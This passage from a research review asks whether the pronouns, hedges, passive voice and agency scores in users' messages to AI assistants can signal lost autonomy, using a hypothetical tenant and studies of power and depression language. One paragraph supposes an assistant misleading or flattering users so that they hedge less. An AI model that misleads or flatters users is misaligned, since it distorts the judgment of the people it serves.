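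Körner and colleagues suggest that the kind of text may explain the difference, since the earlier research used emails, letters and informal chats. This is plausible because people describing themselves have no particular reader to compare their rank with, and the task more or less requires everyone to write "I". The descriptions also averaged about 50 words, so each person's pronoun rate was a rough estimate. The two studies therefore test whether I-talk reveals how powerful a person feels in general better than they test whether people change their pronouns when they write to a superior. They found no evidence that I-talk reveals a general feeling of power, and they are weak evidence on the second question.

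Strangers who read the descriptions rated people who used more first-person singular pronouns as less dominant, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.14. The writers' ratings of their own dominance had almost no relation to their use of these pronouns (0.04 and −0.08). Word rates also matched observers' impressions of personality more closely than the writers' own.

If rank does affect how often people use "I", the effect depends on the writer's rank relative to the reader's. *How your language changes with your power status* (Blattman, 2014) quotes an example from Pennebaker's own correspondence. In the quoted part of a reply to Pennebaker, a "Famous Professor" congratulates him on a conference, approves of a reunion and asks whether the university could find some travel money, all without using "I". Pennebaker was shocked to find that he followed the same pattern in his own emails.

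Ines's April message resembles the professor's reply. She may have come to treat the assistant as a junior, and people don't usually explain their feelings to a junior when they want a letter sent. That would be a change in how she relates to the assistant, but it wouldn't improve her position with her landlord or show whether the decision to refuse was hers.

### "We"

Evidence is mixed on whether using "we" more is a good sign. Higher-status people in Kacewicz and colleagues' studies used it more, and depressed people often use it less. *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media* (2021) found that depressed users wrote more "I" and less "we" than others, and suggests that their lower use of "we" may reflect a weaker sense of belonging. But in the *krisenchat* study, "we" did not predict psychiatric symptoms. It was also the rarest linguistic feature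 examined in that study, so estimating a single user's rate of "we" would take even more text than estimating her rate of "I".

The larger problem is that "we" can refer to different groups of people. Suppose Ines had sent the assistant these three messages:

- "We can't afford this increase."
- "We need to get this letter out today."
- "Should we refuse?"

In the first message, "we" means Ines and her flatmate, and it expresses solidarity. In the second, it means "you", as it can when a manager is talking. This is one way a high rate of "we" could be associated with rank without expressing any warmth towards the people it includes. In the third, "we" means Ines and the assistant. A program would count one first-person plural pronoun in each message.

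Only the third use raises a question specific to AI. Ines might have begun to treat the refusal as a joint decision, which would matter for her autonomy if she no longer checks whether she agrees with it. Or she might be talking the way people do when they work on something with help, much as someone alone says "let's see". The research on rank and depression can't settle this, because "we" in those studies referred only to people. Researchers studying this use would have to work out from the conversation who each "we" includes, and then check separately who made the decision.

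The correlation for a single plural pronoun can easily mislead. Besides counting categories, Körner and colleagues looked for individual words that correlated with sense of power in the general self-descriptions. "Our" had one of the strongest negative correlations, at −0.24, which seems to contradict the idea that powerful people talk about "us". But "groggy", "nervous", "think" and "projectable" had exactly the same correlation, most likely because all of these words were rare in the collection and came from the same unhappy writer.

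### What a change in "I" could mean for self-efficacy

No published study seems to have correlated I-talk with a self-efficacy scale. The nearest evidence concerns related beliefs.

Raskin and Shaw included a questionnaire on locus of control and found no relation between its scores and pronoun use. Their sample of 48 people was too small for this to mean much, because a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.4 or more. They also found no relation between pronoun use and neuroticism. Later research puts that correlation at 0.15, which a study of their size would detect only about one time in six.

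In *Is the Impostor Phenomenon expressed in language?*, Brauer and Proyer (2025) study impostor feelings, which are closer to self-efficacy. People with these feelings doubt their intellectual ability despite good evidence of it, and attribute their successes to luck. The researchers compared 325 people's scores on an impostor questionnaire with the words in their short self-descriptions. Words for anxiety had a correlation of 0.22 with impostor feelings. No other category, including pronouns, exceeded 0.14. An earlier study of 70 people's job applications had linked impostor feelings to longer sentences, more words about causes and rewards, and fewer words about work, but Brauer and Proyer found none of these links.

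Brauer and Proyer's sample was large enough to detect correlations of about 0.15, so they could have missed a link as weak as the one between I-talk and depression. Impostor feelings are also broader than self-efficacy for a particular task. A person can feel like a fraud at work and still be sure she can write to her landlord. Even so, Brauer and Proyer should have found a correlation if I-talk reflected people's doubts about their ability at all strongly.

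A sustained rise in how often a user writes "I" could mean she is more upset, provided she is still writing about the same sorts of things. It could also mean she is now bringing more personal problems to the assistant, or asking for advice where she used to give orders. It would not show that she has less confidence in her abilities. Even if low self-efficacy and neuroticism were the same thing, a correlation of 0.15 means I-talk would account for only about 2% of the differences between people. A fall is at least as ambiguous, because the user may only have learned to write short orders. In languages that often leave the pronoun out, a low count may mean nothing.

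Distress is also a poor measure of lost autonomy. Of the four tenants, the hesitant one would probably say "I" most, because she keeps asking whether she is being unreasonable. Yet she decides for herself. An alarm triggered by rising I-talk would flag her and probably miss the confident tenant, who isn't worried about her false belief.

Reading whole sentences is slower than counting pronouns, but it can distinguish cases that a count treats as the same. "I told him no" and "I had to pay" each contain one "I", but only the first shows the writer in control. For *Deriving Verb Predicates By Clustering Verbs with Arguments* (2017), three trained annotators read sentences from Facebook posts and marked whether the writer was in control or controlled by other people or circumstances. They agreed about 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two labels.

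## Hedging and tentative words

A hedge weakens a claim or softens a request. Ines's January message has several ("I think", "maybe", "I'm not sure") and her April message has none. The meaning of this change depends on why she hedged in January. People hedge for at least four reasons, and Ines could have sent the assistant a message that hedged for each one.

| What the hedge does | Message | Tentative words |
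|---|---|---|
| Reports real uncertainty | "The lease is vague, but notice is maybe two months." | 1 of 10 |
| Softens a request | "Could you maybe make the second paragraph a little shorter?" | 1 of 10 |
| Shows deference | "You know the law, so maybe we use your version." | 1 of 10 |
| Marks self-doubt | "Maybe I'm just not capable of writing letters like this." | 1 of 10 |

All four messages score 10% on the small dictionary used for her January message, but only the last is about her belief in her own ability. The first fairly describes a vague lease, and the second is polite. The third could matter for her autonomy if she takes the assistant's version because it sounds expert and not because she agrees with it.

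People hedge more when things are less certain. In an experiment reported in *Not When But Whether*, English speakers used more low-certainty language when the researchers lowered the certainty of what the speakers were discussing. *Linguistic Certainty in Managerial Announcements* found that company managers worded their forecasts more confidently when their earlier forecasts had been accurate. People may also hedge for other reasons. *Personally speaking*, a study of people talking to a conversational assistant, treats frequent tentative words as a possible sign that someone is disclosing more about themselves.

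Word lists can also count a hedge as certainty. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) compared word counts with a language model's classifications of sentences from interviews with four public figures. A list of emphatic words flagged 547 sentences by the investor Ray Dalio as certain, but the model classified 135 of these as hedged and 88 as neutral, 41% in total. In one, Dalio says he can be "never absolutely totally confident", and the list counts both "never" and "absolutely" as certainty. In another, it counts the "certain" in "a certain body". These examples are hard to dispute, but nobody coded the sentences by hand, so the 41% measures how often the two methods disagreed, not how often the word list was wrong.

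Chen's main result is less convincing. In months when the speakers used more negative words, they also used more emphatic words (correlations from 0.73 to 0.93), but the link largely disappeared when the model did the classifying. Chen blames the word lists. But the formula for the word scores divides a month's total matches by the *average* length of an interview, so a month with five interviews scores about five times as high in every category as a month with one. That alone would make any two categories rise and fall together, and negative words did correlate about as strongly with hedges as with emphatic words.

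### "Powerless speech"

The idea that hedges reveal a lack of power goes back to the linguist Robin Lakoff. In 1973 she proposed that women speak more tentatively than men because they hold a subordinate position in society. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren’t They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) lists the forms she had in mind: hedges such as "I guess" and "kind of", disclaimers such as "I'm not sure if this is right", tag questions such as "isn't it?", and intensifiers such as "so" in "so hard". Lakoff had little data and asked other researchers to test her claims. Some argued that these forms are associated with low status in either sex, and renamed them "powerless language". Later work added hesitations such as "um" to the list.

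Some evidence links hedging to a speaker's position. The anthropologist William O'Barr studied more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses hedged more than judges and expert witnesses. Kacewicz and colleagues likewise found that lower-ranking people use more tentative words. But a defendant also knows less law than a judge and has more to lose from a wrong answer, so some of those hedges may have been accurate.

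Most of the experiments concern how people judge speakers. Researchers write a powerful and a powerless version of the same message, and people generally rate the speaker of the powerful version as more competent and credible. It is hard to say how much of this is due to hedges, because a typical powerless message also contains hesitations, intensifiers, polite forms and fillers such as "you know", according to *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies* (1989). *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion* (2011) varied hedges and tag questions separately, and the effects it highlights on how people judged the speaker came from tag questions.

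Hedging doesn't always lower listeners' opinion of a speaker. In *Impressive Words*, the American public approved of Congress more when its members spoke more tentatively (a correlation of 0.46). This was an exploratory result from a search through 63 linguistic predictors, so it may not replicate. One explanation the paper offers is that tentative speakers seem humble and open to other people's opinions.

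None of these studies asked speakers how they felt. Leaper and Robnett tried to infer it from the circumstances in which people hedge. They combined 29 studies of face-to-face conversation, with 3,502 people, and found that women spoke slightly more tentatively than men, by 0.23 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen woman would be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. They concluded that the difference reflects sensitivity to other people rather than a lack of assertiveness. However, it was larger in groups than in pairs, which they had reasoned would point to assertiveness rather than sensitivity.

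### Hedges and felt power

The best evidence on hedges also comes from the two studies in which Körner and colleagues found almost no link between sense of power and "I". In each study, the writers completed the Personal Sense of Power Scale about themselves, and strangers read the 200 self-descriptions and rated the writers on a version of the same scale. The first study had 105 readers, who rated ten writers each, and the second had 202, who rated five each, so each writer received about five ratings. Most of the readers were students.

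EJP Blog's *the language of power dominance and prestige* quotes a description whose writer claims to "feel rather self-confident". The table shows how the rates of various kinds of words correlated with writers' and readers' ratings of the writers' power.

| Word category | Own rating, study 1 | Own rating, study 2 | Readers, study 1 | Readers, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative ("maybe", "perhaps") | −0.17 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
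| Negations ("no", "never") | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Differentiation ("although", "other") | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Anger | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Reward ("obtain", "optimism") | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Discrepancy ("lack", "regret") | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Negative emotion | −0.23 | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Sadness | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.28 | −0.08 |
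| Positive emotion | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Power ("high", "over") | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Interrogatives | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Körner and colleagues count a link as replicated if the correlation is at least 0.12 in the same direction in both studies. For people's own sense of power, the first five categories in the table meet this criterion. The links with positive emotion, negative emotion, anxiety and sadness appeared only when people described themselves in general, and the link with discrepancy words only when they described themselves at work. The correlation with interrogatives changed sign, as can happen by chance when researchers test dozens of categories on texts of about 50 words.

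Tentative words are a more trustworthy cue than most in the table. The first study was exploratory, but before the second, the researchers preregistered six predictions about the language of people who feel powerful. Only the prediction that such people would use fewer tentative words held up. The other five concerned emotional language, and none of those correlations reached 0.12. Readers also relied on tentative words about as much as they should have. By contrast, readers took power words as a sign of power in both studies, but these words had little relation to the writers' own ratings.

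The effect is still small. The two correlations average about −0.23, so tentative words would account for about 5% of the variation in people's sense of power. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 18% of people in the top tenth for hedging would also be in the bottom tenth for sense of power, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated.

Even these correlations are somewhat higher than anyone monitoring real messages could expect, because Körner and colleagues adjusted them upwards to make up for LIWC's imperfect reliability. Monitoring would have to use the unadjusted counts. If the reliability of tentative words were 0.59, the general figure that Brauer and Proyer use for LIWC, the unadjusted correlations would be about −0.13 and −0.22.

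Reading the descriptions worked better than counting any one kind of word. The average rating from five strangers correlated with the writer's own rating at 0.50 in the first study and 0.37 in the second. Some of that agreement came from people who felt powerful describing themselves more positively. The correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.26 when the researchers controlled for positivity, which a separate group of readers had judged.

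The task may also have made the word counts more informative, because someone who writes "maybe" in a description of herself is usually hedging a claim about herself. In a message to an assistant, she may be hedging a claim about something else, such as her lease.

### From felt power to autonomy

Sense of power concerns a person's influence over other people. One item on the scale is about whether others often ignore the person's ideas and opinions. A tenant whose landlord ignores her might truthfully agree with that item and still have made up her own mind about the rent. Hedges would be evidence about autonomy only if they tracked a feeling closer to it, such as self-efficacy, and if that feeling fell when autonomy did.

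There is little direct evidence on hedging and self-efficacy. The closest is Brauer and Proyer's study of impostor feelings, which found essentially no link with hedges or pronouns. Its writing task was almost the same as the one in Körner and colleagues' first study. Brauer and Proyer would probably have found a link as strong as the −0.28 in Körner and colleagues' second study, but hedges could still be weakly linked to self-doubt.

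*The Impact of Personality Factors and Preceding User Comments* suggests the opposite. People commented on research about deep brain stimulation in a simulated online forum, and those with higher academic self-efficacy referred more to how tentative the findings were (a correlation of 0.28). The measure seems to capture what the comments discussed, not how many hedges they contained. But self-efficacy and hedging could go together, because it takes some confidence in one's own judgment to write "this might not hold up" about a published finding.

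Learning can also raise a user's rate of tentative words. Suppose Ines is sure that her rent increase is illegal, and the assistant correctly explains that it depends on when her landlord gave notice. She replies, "So maybe it's legal, if he wrote before March?" She is more tentative because she now understands her position better. A monitor that treated hedging as a sign of disempowerment would flag this exchange even though the assistant had helped her.

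Users might instead hedge less when an assistant misleads or flatters them, which would be more worrying. In Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing game, talking to a chatbot made players more confident but left most of them wrong. Players gave their confidence as a number, so the game didn't test whether they would also hedge less. That prediction rests on the assumption that people hedge less when they feel surer, which is also what makes hedges attractive as a marker.

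People can use fewer uncertain words even when events are no clearer. In *Tweeting Under Uncertainty*, Vives, de Bruin and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 20 million tweets with a dictionary of 297 uncertainty words. Uncertain language rose sharply at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But it fell by more than 20% when the attack on the US Capitol began in January 2021, although nobody knew how the day would end. Expressions of moral outrage rose by nearly 60%. Vives and colleagues suggest that people express outrage with confidence, and so may express less doubt.

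Different people were posting from hour to hour, and they may have moved to subjects that call for fewer hedges, so the drop doesn't show that any one person became more certain. A provider that averaged hedging across its assistant's users would have the same problem. It might see hedging fall and conclude that users were becoming more self-confident when they were only angrier.

Deference causes a different problem, because it can remove hedges altogether. When Ines writes "You know the law, so maybe we use your version", she still has a version of her own to compare with the assistant's. If she later stops forming one, she has nothing to hedge, and her message might just be "Use that." Her tentative score would be lowest when she relied on the assistant most.

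Checking whether users hedge in the right places would be more informative. A user with good judgment should hedge more on claims that turn out to be false than on true ones, however often she says "maybe" overall. The confident tenant would fail this test because she states a false claim about her rent without any doubt. But someone who knows tenancy law would have to check each claim, which is much more work than counting words.

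## Passive voice and the vocabulary of control

Ines's April message has two passives, "Increase is refused" and "needs to be sent". Both leave out the person who acts, as English passives usually do. The suspicion that powerless people write this way is old. George Orwell thought the passive could help to disempower people, and the anthropologist Alessandro Duranti found that high-ranking speakers in a Samoan village tended to make clear who did what. Most such evidence came from close reading of small numbers of texts. Simchon and colleagues counted passives in millions of texts, and their three studies are the most direct test so far of whether people's control over their lives shows in their grammar.

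### Finding passives

The researchers used spaCy, a program that analyses the grammar of each sentence and so avoids LIWC's trouble with "is". A text's score is the number of passive auxiliaries it contains, such as "is" in "the increase is refused" or "got" in "the ball got kicked". The method probably undercounts passives in messages typed as notes, because a phrase like "increase refused" has no auxiliary and would score zero.

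Simchon and colleagues used the passive voice as a proxy for non-agentive language, meaning wording that leaves out who did something. They cite estimates that about 70% of passives omit the agent. The rest name it, as in "The increase was refused by the tenant". Many active sentences also omit the agent, such as "The vase broke".

To check how well passives stand in for non-agentive wording, one person read 100 texts from each study and counted the non-agentive wording. The rank correlation between her counts and spaCy's counts of passives was 0.70 for essays, 0.54 for tweets and 0.57 for Reddit posts. Squaring these figures suggests that passives captured about half of the variation in non-agentive wording in the essays and about 30% in the tweets and Reddit posts. Both counts also tend to rise with text length, which would produce some correlation by itself.

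### Essays about power

The first study used essays by 835 people recruited online. About half wrote about a time when they had power over others, and the rest about a time when others had power over them. After adjustment for length, the low-power essays had 65% more passives (95% confidence interval 35% to 102%). They also had 29% more first-person singular words.

One group's task was to describe being controlled, so its extra passives may reflect the events described rather than how the writers felt as they wrote. Someone remembering a bad job has good reason to write "I was told to work on Sunday", whatever her mood now, because the passive keeps the sentence about her rather than her boss.

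Simchon and colleagues point out that a sentence's grammatical voice can differ from what its content suggests. "I was chosen as most likely to succeed" describes a success in the passive voice, while "I now realize I am worthless" is active. But the two essay topics made voice and content vary together, because one asked for stories in which other people did things to the writer.

Passives also differ in whom they leave out. "I was told to work on Sunday" omits the boss, while "Increase is refused" omits Ines herself, which is what worried the observer. The low-power topic mostly leads writers to use passives that omit someone else. SpaCy counts both kinds the same way, so even a strong link between powerlessness and passives in these essays might not apply to Ines's writing.

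To check whether the two groups differed in sense of control, the researchers used a computer to compare the essays with questionnaire items. The check therefore relied on the same essays, on the same assigned topics. A cleaner experiment would have people recall being powerless and then write about something unrelated, such as their kitchen. If passives rose there too, the subject matter could not explain the increase.

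Past results with the essay task give some reason to doubt that they would. The essays came from an attempt to replicate a 2006 finding that power affects how well people take others' perspectives. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports mixed evidence. Results from the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction, but those from the British online sample and the in-person sample did not. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which includes 1 (no effect). FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists a failed replication in the Many Labs 3 project.

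Calin-Jageman's laboratory got a similar result when it tested another reported effect of feeling powerful, better performance at golf and darts. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, found a difference in motor skill of only 0.09 standard deviations among 603 people, and could not rule out zero. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, defend the recall task. They argue that its effects depend on how easily people can recall an episode, so some replications may have failed because participants struggled to think of one.

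The 65% figure still stands, since the passives are there in the essays, but it is weaker evidence of how the writers felt. If recalling powerlessness has little effect on what people do next, the passives more likely came from the story the writers had to tell than from a change in their feelings.

### Followers and forums

In the second study, people wrote about topics they chose themselves. Simchon and colleagues took 26.5 million American tweets from 2019 and compared 2.7 million users' average number of passives per tweet with their number of followers, which served as a measure of social rank. For each additional passive per tweet, the model predicted 46% fewer followers.

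That figure compares someone who uses the passive once in every tweet with someone who never uses it, which is an unusually large difference. For a more ordinary difference, such as one passive in every ten tweets compared with none, the same model implies about 6% fewer followers (0.54^0.1 ≈ 0.94). The link was also weaker among users who referred to themselves more. It would disappear for someone who did so about three more times per tweet than the typical user, which is rare (0.54 × 1.23³ ≈ 1).

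Follower count is a loose proxy for agency. The researchers say that it may reflect the quality of what someone posts, and that a person can feel powerless in daily life but powerful in front of an online audience. Each additional first-person word per tweet was also associated with 33% fewer followers. This fits the idea that lower-ranking people say "I" more, but a newspaper's account would also have many followers and little reason to say "I".

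In the third study, Simchon and colleagues compared posts in a Reddit forum about depression with posts elsewhere on the site, reasoning that depression often brings a loss of control. They drew three separate samples, totaling 43,140 posts. For the third sample, they added forums for practical help with topics such as cooking or programming, because people in the depression forum are also asking for support.

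| Posts in the depression forum compared with | Extra passives | Extra first-person singular words |
|---|---|---|
| Random forums, first sample | 26% | 154% |
| Random forums, second sample | 42% | 156% |
| Random forums, third sample | 16% | 106% |
| Practical support forums, third sample | 5% | 93% |

The direction of the result replicated, but its size depended on the comparison group. The researchers had to abandon their planned analysis of the first sample because most posts contained no passives, but they preregistered the second sample as a replication and found a larger difference. When the comparison was with other people asking for help, the difference in passives shrank to about 5%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 10%. The practical support forums had 10% more passives than the random ones, although the researchers hadn't chosen them for low agency. Someone asking for programming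 help may write "the function is called twice" just to describe the problem.

Self-reference hardly shrank in the same comparison, as expected from its link with depression. Counting "I" would identify posts from the depression forum far better than counting passives.

Simchon and colleagues had no depression scores for the people who posted in the forum study, and they call it more circumstantial than the other two. They write that all three comparisons involve personal agency but also other things that could affect wording, and that all three are in English. They also can't tell whether the passives in the second and third studies reflect a lasting trait or a passing state, which is the question that matters most for Ines.

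Even a marker that tracked a temporary state would be hard to measure in one person's messages. Suppose Ines normally uses one passive in every 100 words. By the formula used earlier for "I", detecting a 65% rise would take about 4,800 words per period, or 240 messages of 20 words. Detecting a 5% rise would take about 640,000 words per period, or 32,000 messages.

### Words that sound agentic

Grammatical measures miss most of what a sentence means, so other researchers look for agency in the vocabulary. The simplest method is a dictionary of words about action, control and achievement, such as "achieve", "fix" and "control", scored like any LIWC category. *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences* (Witkowska, Beneda and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who spontaneously used more agentic language also reported more agency, and in which getting people to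 use such language raised the agency they reported. This is closer to the evidence required for premise 2 than a count of followers is, because it compares people's wording with what they say about themselves.

A finer-grained list rates nearly 2,000 verbs by how much control, or agency, they give their subject. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* uses it to measure how writers portray groups of people. Verbs such as "searched for", "attack" and "praise" give their subject high agency, while "waited for", "doubt" and "need" give low agency. The list would misjudge many requests. For example, "I need this by Friday" is an order, but the list would give its subject low agency because the verb is "need".

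Some psychologists go further and treat verbs in general as a sign of agency, because verbs suggest action and nouns suggest stability. Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz (2023), in *Verbs are associated with agency*, examine this link in natural language. A small experiment gives a reason for caution about using the link to infer people's states. Suitner, Formanowicz and colleagues, in *Agency, mood and grammar*, had 98 Italians listen to sad or happy music while twice listing verbs and nouns to describe themselves. The researchers expected sad music to reduce the number of verbs, but it had no significant effect on verbs. The sad group did list more nouns the second time.

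Even the result for nouns is not entirely clear. The sad group's average rose from 2.3 nouns to 3.5 because it started low, while the happy group's fell from 3.8 to the same level. The sad music may also have been too weak to test the idea, since its listeners still rated their mood at 6.2 out of 9.

Word lists for agency have trouble with context, such as telling "hard working" from "hardly working". *BERTAgent* (Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues, 2025) tried to fix this by training a language model on texts that people had rated for how much agency they conveyed. In four validation studies, the model did better than earlier word-counting tools. The BERTAgent documentation shows what the model can detect, using examples scored from −1 to 1.

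| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "striving to achieve my goals" | 0.73 |
| "struggling to achieve my goals" | −0.67 |
| "hard working individual" | 0.44 |
| "hardly working individual" | −0.57 |
| "this car runs on gasoline with lead" | −0.03 |

The model learns how agentic a text sounds to a reader, which may not match how the writer feels. The first two examples also show that agency in this sense differs from autonomy. Someone struggling to achieve her goals has goals of her own and is still trying. If Ines wrote that she was struggling to make her landlord accept her refusal, she would probably get a low score, even though she was persisting with her own decision. The confident tenant, who announces that she is fighting an illegal increase, would probably get a high one.

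### Similarity to a questionnaire

Simchon and colleagues also used a method that needs neither a word list nor ratings of texts. It is called contextualized construct representation, or CCR, and it scores a text by how closely it resembles the items of a psychological questionnaire. A language model turns every item and every post into a vector, here a list of 384 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The researchers average the items' vectors to get one vector q for the questionnaire. The score of a post with vector x is the cosine of the angle between the two:

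cos(x, q) = (x · q) / (|x| |q|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

The method produced some of the largest effects in this literature. Posts in the depression forum resembled questionnaire items about lacking control more than posts in random forums did, with average scores of 0.45 and 0.10, a difference of 2.74 standard deviations. A random post from the depression forum would score higher than a random post from one of the other forums about 97% of the time.

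Most of this is probably due to topic. Questionnaire items about control and depression are personal statements about feelings and life, and so are posts in a depression forum, while posts in a random forum may be about football or graphics cards. A post that read "I finally feel in control of my life again" could well score high for *lacking* control, because it is about the same subject. Rewording the items doesn't solve this. To make every depression item indicate depression, the researchers negated the positive ones, such as a statement about having felt hopeful. But a statement and its negation share a topic and most of their words, so a post that resembles one will usually resemble the other.

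This can be checked against the researchers' own results. In the essay study, both groups wrote about power, so their topics were much closer. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations. A positive number means that the group expected to have less agency scored as having less.

| Score | Depression forum and random forums | Low-power and high-power essays |
|---|---|---|
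| Similarity to items on lacking control | 2.74 | 0.16 |
| Similarity to depression items | 2.48 | 0.48 |
| Position between external and internal control | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Similarity to items on lacking control separated the forums 17 times as well as it separated the essays. Yet people in one of the essay groups had just described other people controlling them, which is a very direct statement of lacking control. If the score mainly measured control, it should have separated the essays better.

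The last row of the table behaves differently because the researchers scored posts along the line between two opposite sets of items. The locus of control questionnaire has equal numbers of internal items, which attribute outcomes to oneself, and external items, which attribute them to outside forces. The average vector of the external items can be written as t + s and that of the internal items as t − s, where t is what the two sets share, including their topic, and s is what separates them. If x is a post's vector, its similarity to the external items alone depends on x · t + x · s, and the topic can swamp the rest through the first term. The line from the internal average to the external one is 2s, so t drops out. On this score the difference between the forums was 0.66, which means that in a random pair with one post from each forum, the post from the depression forum would be the more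 "external" about 68% of the time.

The comparison isn't exact, because locus of control and sense of control are different questionnaires. A two-pole score also doesn't remove every effect of topic, since some subjects give people more reason to mention luck or other people's decisions. But an effect of 0.66 is a more believable estimate than 2.74 of how much the two groups of posts differ in their language about control. In a sample of 81,606 Twitter users, none of the three measures had a clear link with follower count at the usual 95% level.

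A better language model may not help much with this problem. *Neural text embeddings in psychological research*, a methods guide, argues that when researchers score text by similarity, older word vectors, which ignore context, may carry over between kinds of text better than vectors from large language models. Ines might ask for help with a spreadsheet one day and with a quarrel with her sister the next. The similarity between her messages and a questionnaire about control would probably jump, whether or not her control had changed.

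### Posts about life after childbirth

Witkowska and colleagues compared texts that were all about the months after giving birth. They used BERTAgent to score 17,664 tweets and 3,033 Reddit posts from 2021, this time on a scale from −100 to 100. A sentence about running a first kilometre scored 56, one about sinking deeper and deeper scored −47, and a question about how long to have a doula (a birth companion) scored close to zero.

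Witkowska and colleagues first had a program sort the texts from each site into 20 topics. Topics whose typical words were closer in meaning to "depression" had lower agency scores, with correlations of −0.60 on Twitter and −0.54 on Reddit. But closeness to "depression" also measures what people are writing about. Tweets campaigning for better postpartum depression care had an average agency score of −10.0, almost as low as the −11.7 for a topic made up largely of personal stories about the condition, although few of the campaigning tweets described the writer's own experience. The researchers treat this stage as preliminary for that reason.

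Lower agency scores also went with more negative emotion words (−0.43 on Twitter and −0.48 on Reddit) and, less strongly, with more first-person singular words (−0.12 and −0.34). Half of the tweets had 22 words or fewer, so their word rates were very rough, which may help explain the weaker link with first-person singular words on Twitter.

The better test compared the scores with human judgments. Two psychologists read 2,000 of the tweets and 500 of the Reddit posts, and a third settled their disagreements. They marked a post only if it showed that the writer herself currently felt down or had lost interest in things. With emotion words and "I" held constant, a BERTAgent score ten points lower went with about 50% higher odds of a mark for tweets and roughly double the odds for Reddit posts. Adding the agency score to a model that already had those word counts reduced the model's misfit by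 about 4% on each site, so the score provides some information beyond the older markers, but not a great deal.

Witkowska and colleagues did not preregister either study, had no diagnoses for the women, and never asked them how much control they felt they had. The psychologists judged the same words that BERTAgent scored, and a post about having no energy for anything will sound both depressed and low in agency to almost any reader.

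A low score can also come from the writer's circumstances rather than their state of mind. On Reddit, sentences about lost sleep averaged −10.3, about the same as those about physical pain. A mother whose baby wakes her every two hours has little control over her nights, and she can say so without being depressed or less able to make her own decisions.

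## How messages to a chatbot differ from essays and posts

Premise 3 assumes that links between feelings and wording in one register (the style of language that goes with a situation) carry over to another. The people who wrote about power for Simchon and colleagues, or described themselves for Körner and colleagues, had to write about their own lives. But someone typing to an assistant usually wants something done.

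*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) classified 2,000 English messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public, half from 2023 and half from 2025. About 98% were requests for a task or for information. In both years, more than 40% of the requests were orders, fragments or pasted material without any instruction. None of these forms needs a grammatical subject, so a missing "I" is normal in them.

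### One request in four forms

Suppose Ines has written to her landlord and is slightly worried that the letter is too harsh. With the same worry, she could ask the assistant about it in any of the four ways below. The tentative words are again "maybe", "perhaps", "if" and "seem*". The last two columns give the share of requests that took each form in Šekrst and Karlić's samples.

| Form | Message | First-person singular | Tentative | 2023 | 2025 |
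|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "I need my letter to the landlord checked. I worry that it's too harsh." | 3 of 14 = 21.4% | 0 | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question | "Could you check my letter to the landlord and tell me if it seems too harsh?" | 2 of 16 = 12.5% | 2 of 16 = 12.5% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Order | "Check whether this letter to the landlord is too harsh." | 0 | 0 | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Fragment | "letter to landlord. maybe too harsh?" | 0 | 1 of 6 = 16.7% | 4.3% | 9.0% |

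The rates of tentative words and "I" don't rise and fall together. The fragment has the highest rate of tentative words but no "I", while the statement, which expresses her worry most openly, has no tentative words. The order has neither, partly because it uses "whether" where the question uses "if".

If many users shifted from one form to another, their average rates would change even if their feelings didn't. The shares in the table did shift between 2023 and 2025. Šekrst and Karlić can't tell whether individuals changed their habits or different people started using ChatGPT, and the conversations people share may be unusual. They found the opposite trends in a preliminary sample from a forum where ChatGPT users trade prompting tips, so a single correction wouldn't work for everyone.

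### Words the user didn't write

Most messages to assistants are very short, but a few are very long. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 long English conversations with GPT-4o in *Who Accommodates Whom?*. The median user message had 18 tokens (roughly words), but the average was 324, mainly because some users pasted in long texts. At least half of the messages were therefore shorter than LIWC's developers recommend.

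Pooling a user's messages makes up for their short length but lets pasted text dominate the sample. Ten messages with an average of 324 words and a median of 18 could be nine of 18 words and one of 3,078. If the user writes "I" once in each short message, the word makes up 5.6% of the text in those nine. If the tenth message is a pasted lease that never uses "I", the rate across all ten is 0.3%.

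Computer code can cause errors in word counts. Programmers often name a counter "i", as in "for i in range(10)", and a program that ignores capital letters will count that "i" as a first-person pronoun. It may also count the "if" in a line of code as a tentative word. Chen and colleagues' program ignored capitals, and 465 of their conversations were about coding, so their pronoun rates may include some of these counters.

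Text drafted by an AI is harder to deal with because it looks like the user's own writing. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter for Ines that begins "I would perhaps suggest", and the next day she pastes it back and writes "shorter". A program would count the assistant's "I" and "perhaps" as hers. If she relies on such drafts more each month, her scores will move closer to the assistant's even if her own phrasing stays the same. A provider could search her messages for text that its own assistant wrote, but it would miss drafts from other companies' assistants and might miss drafts she had edited.

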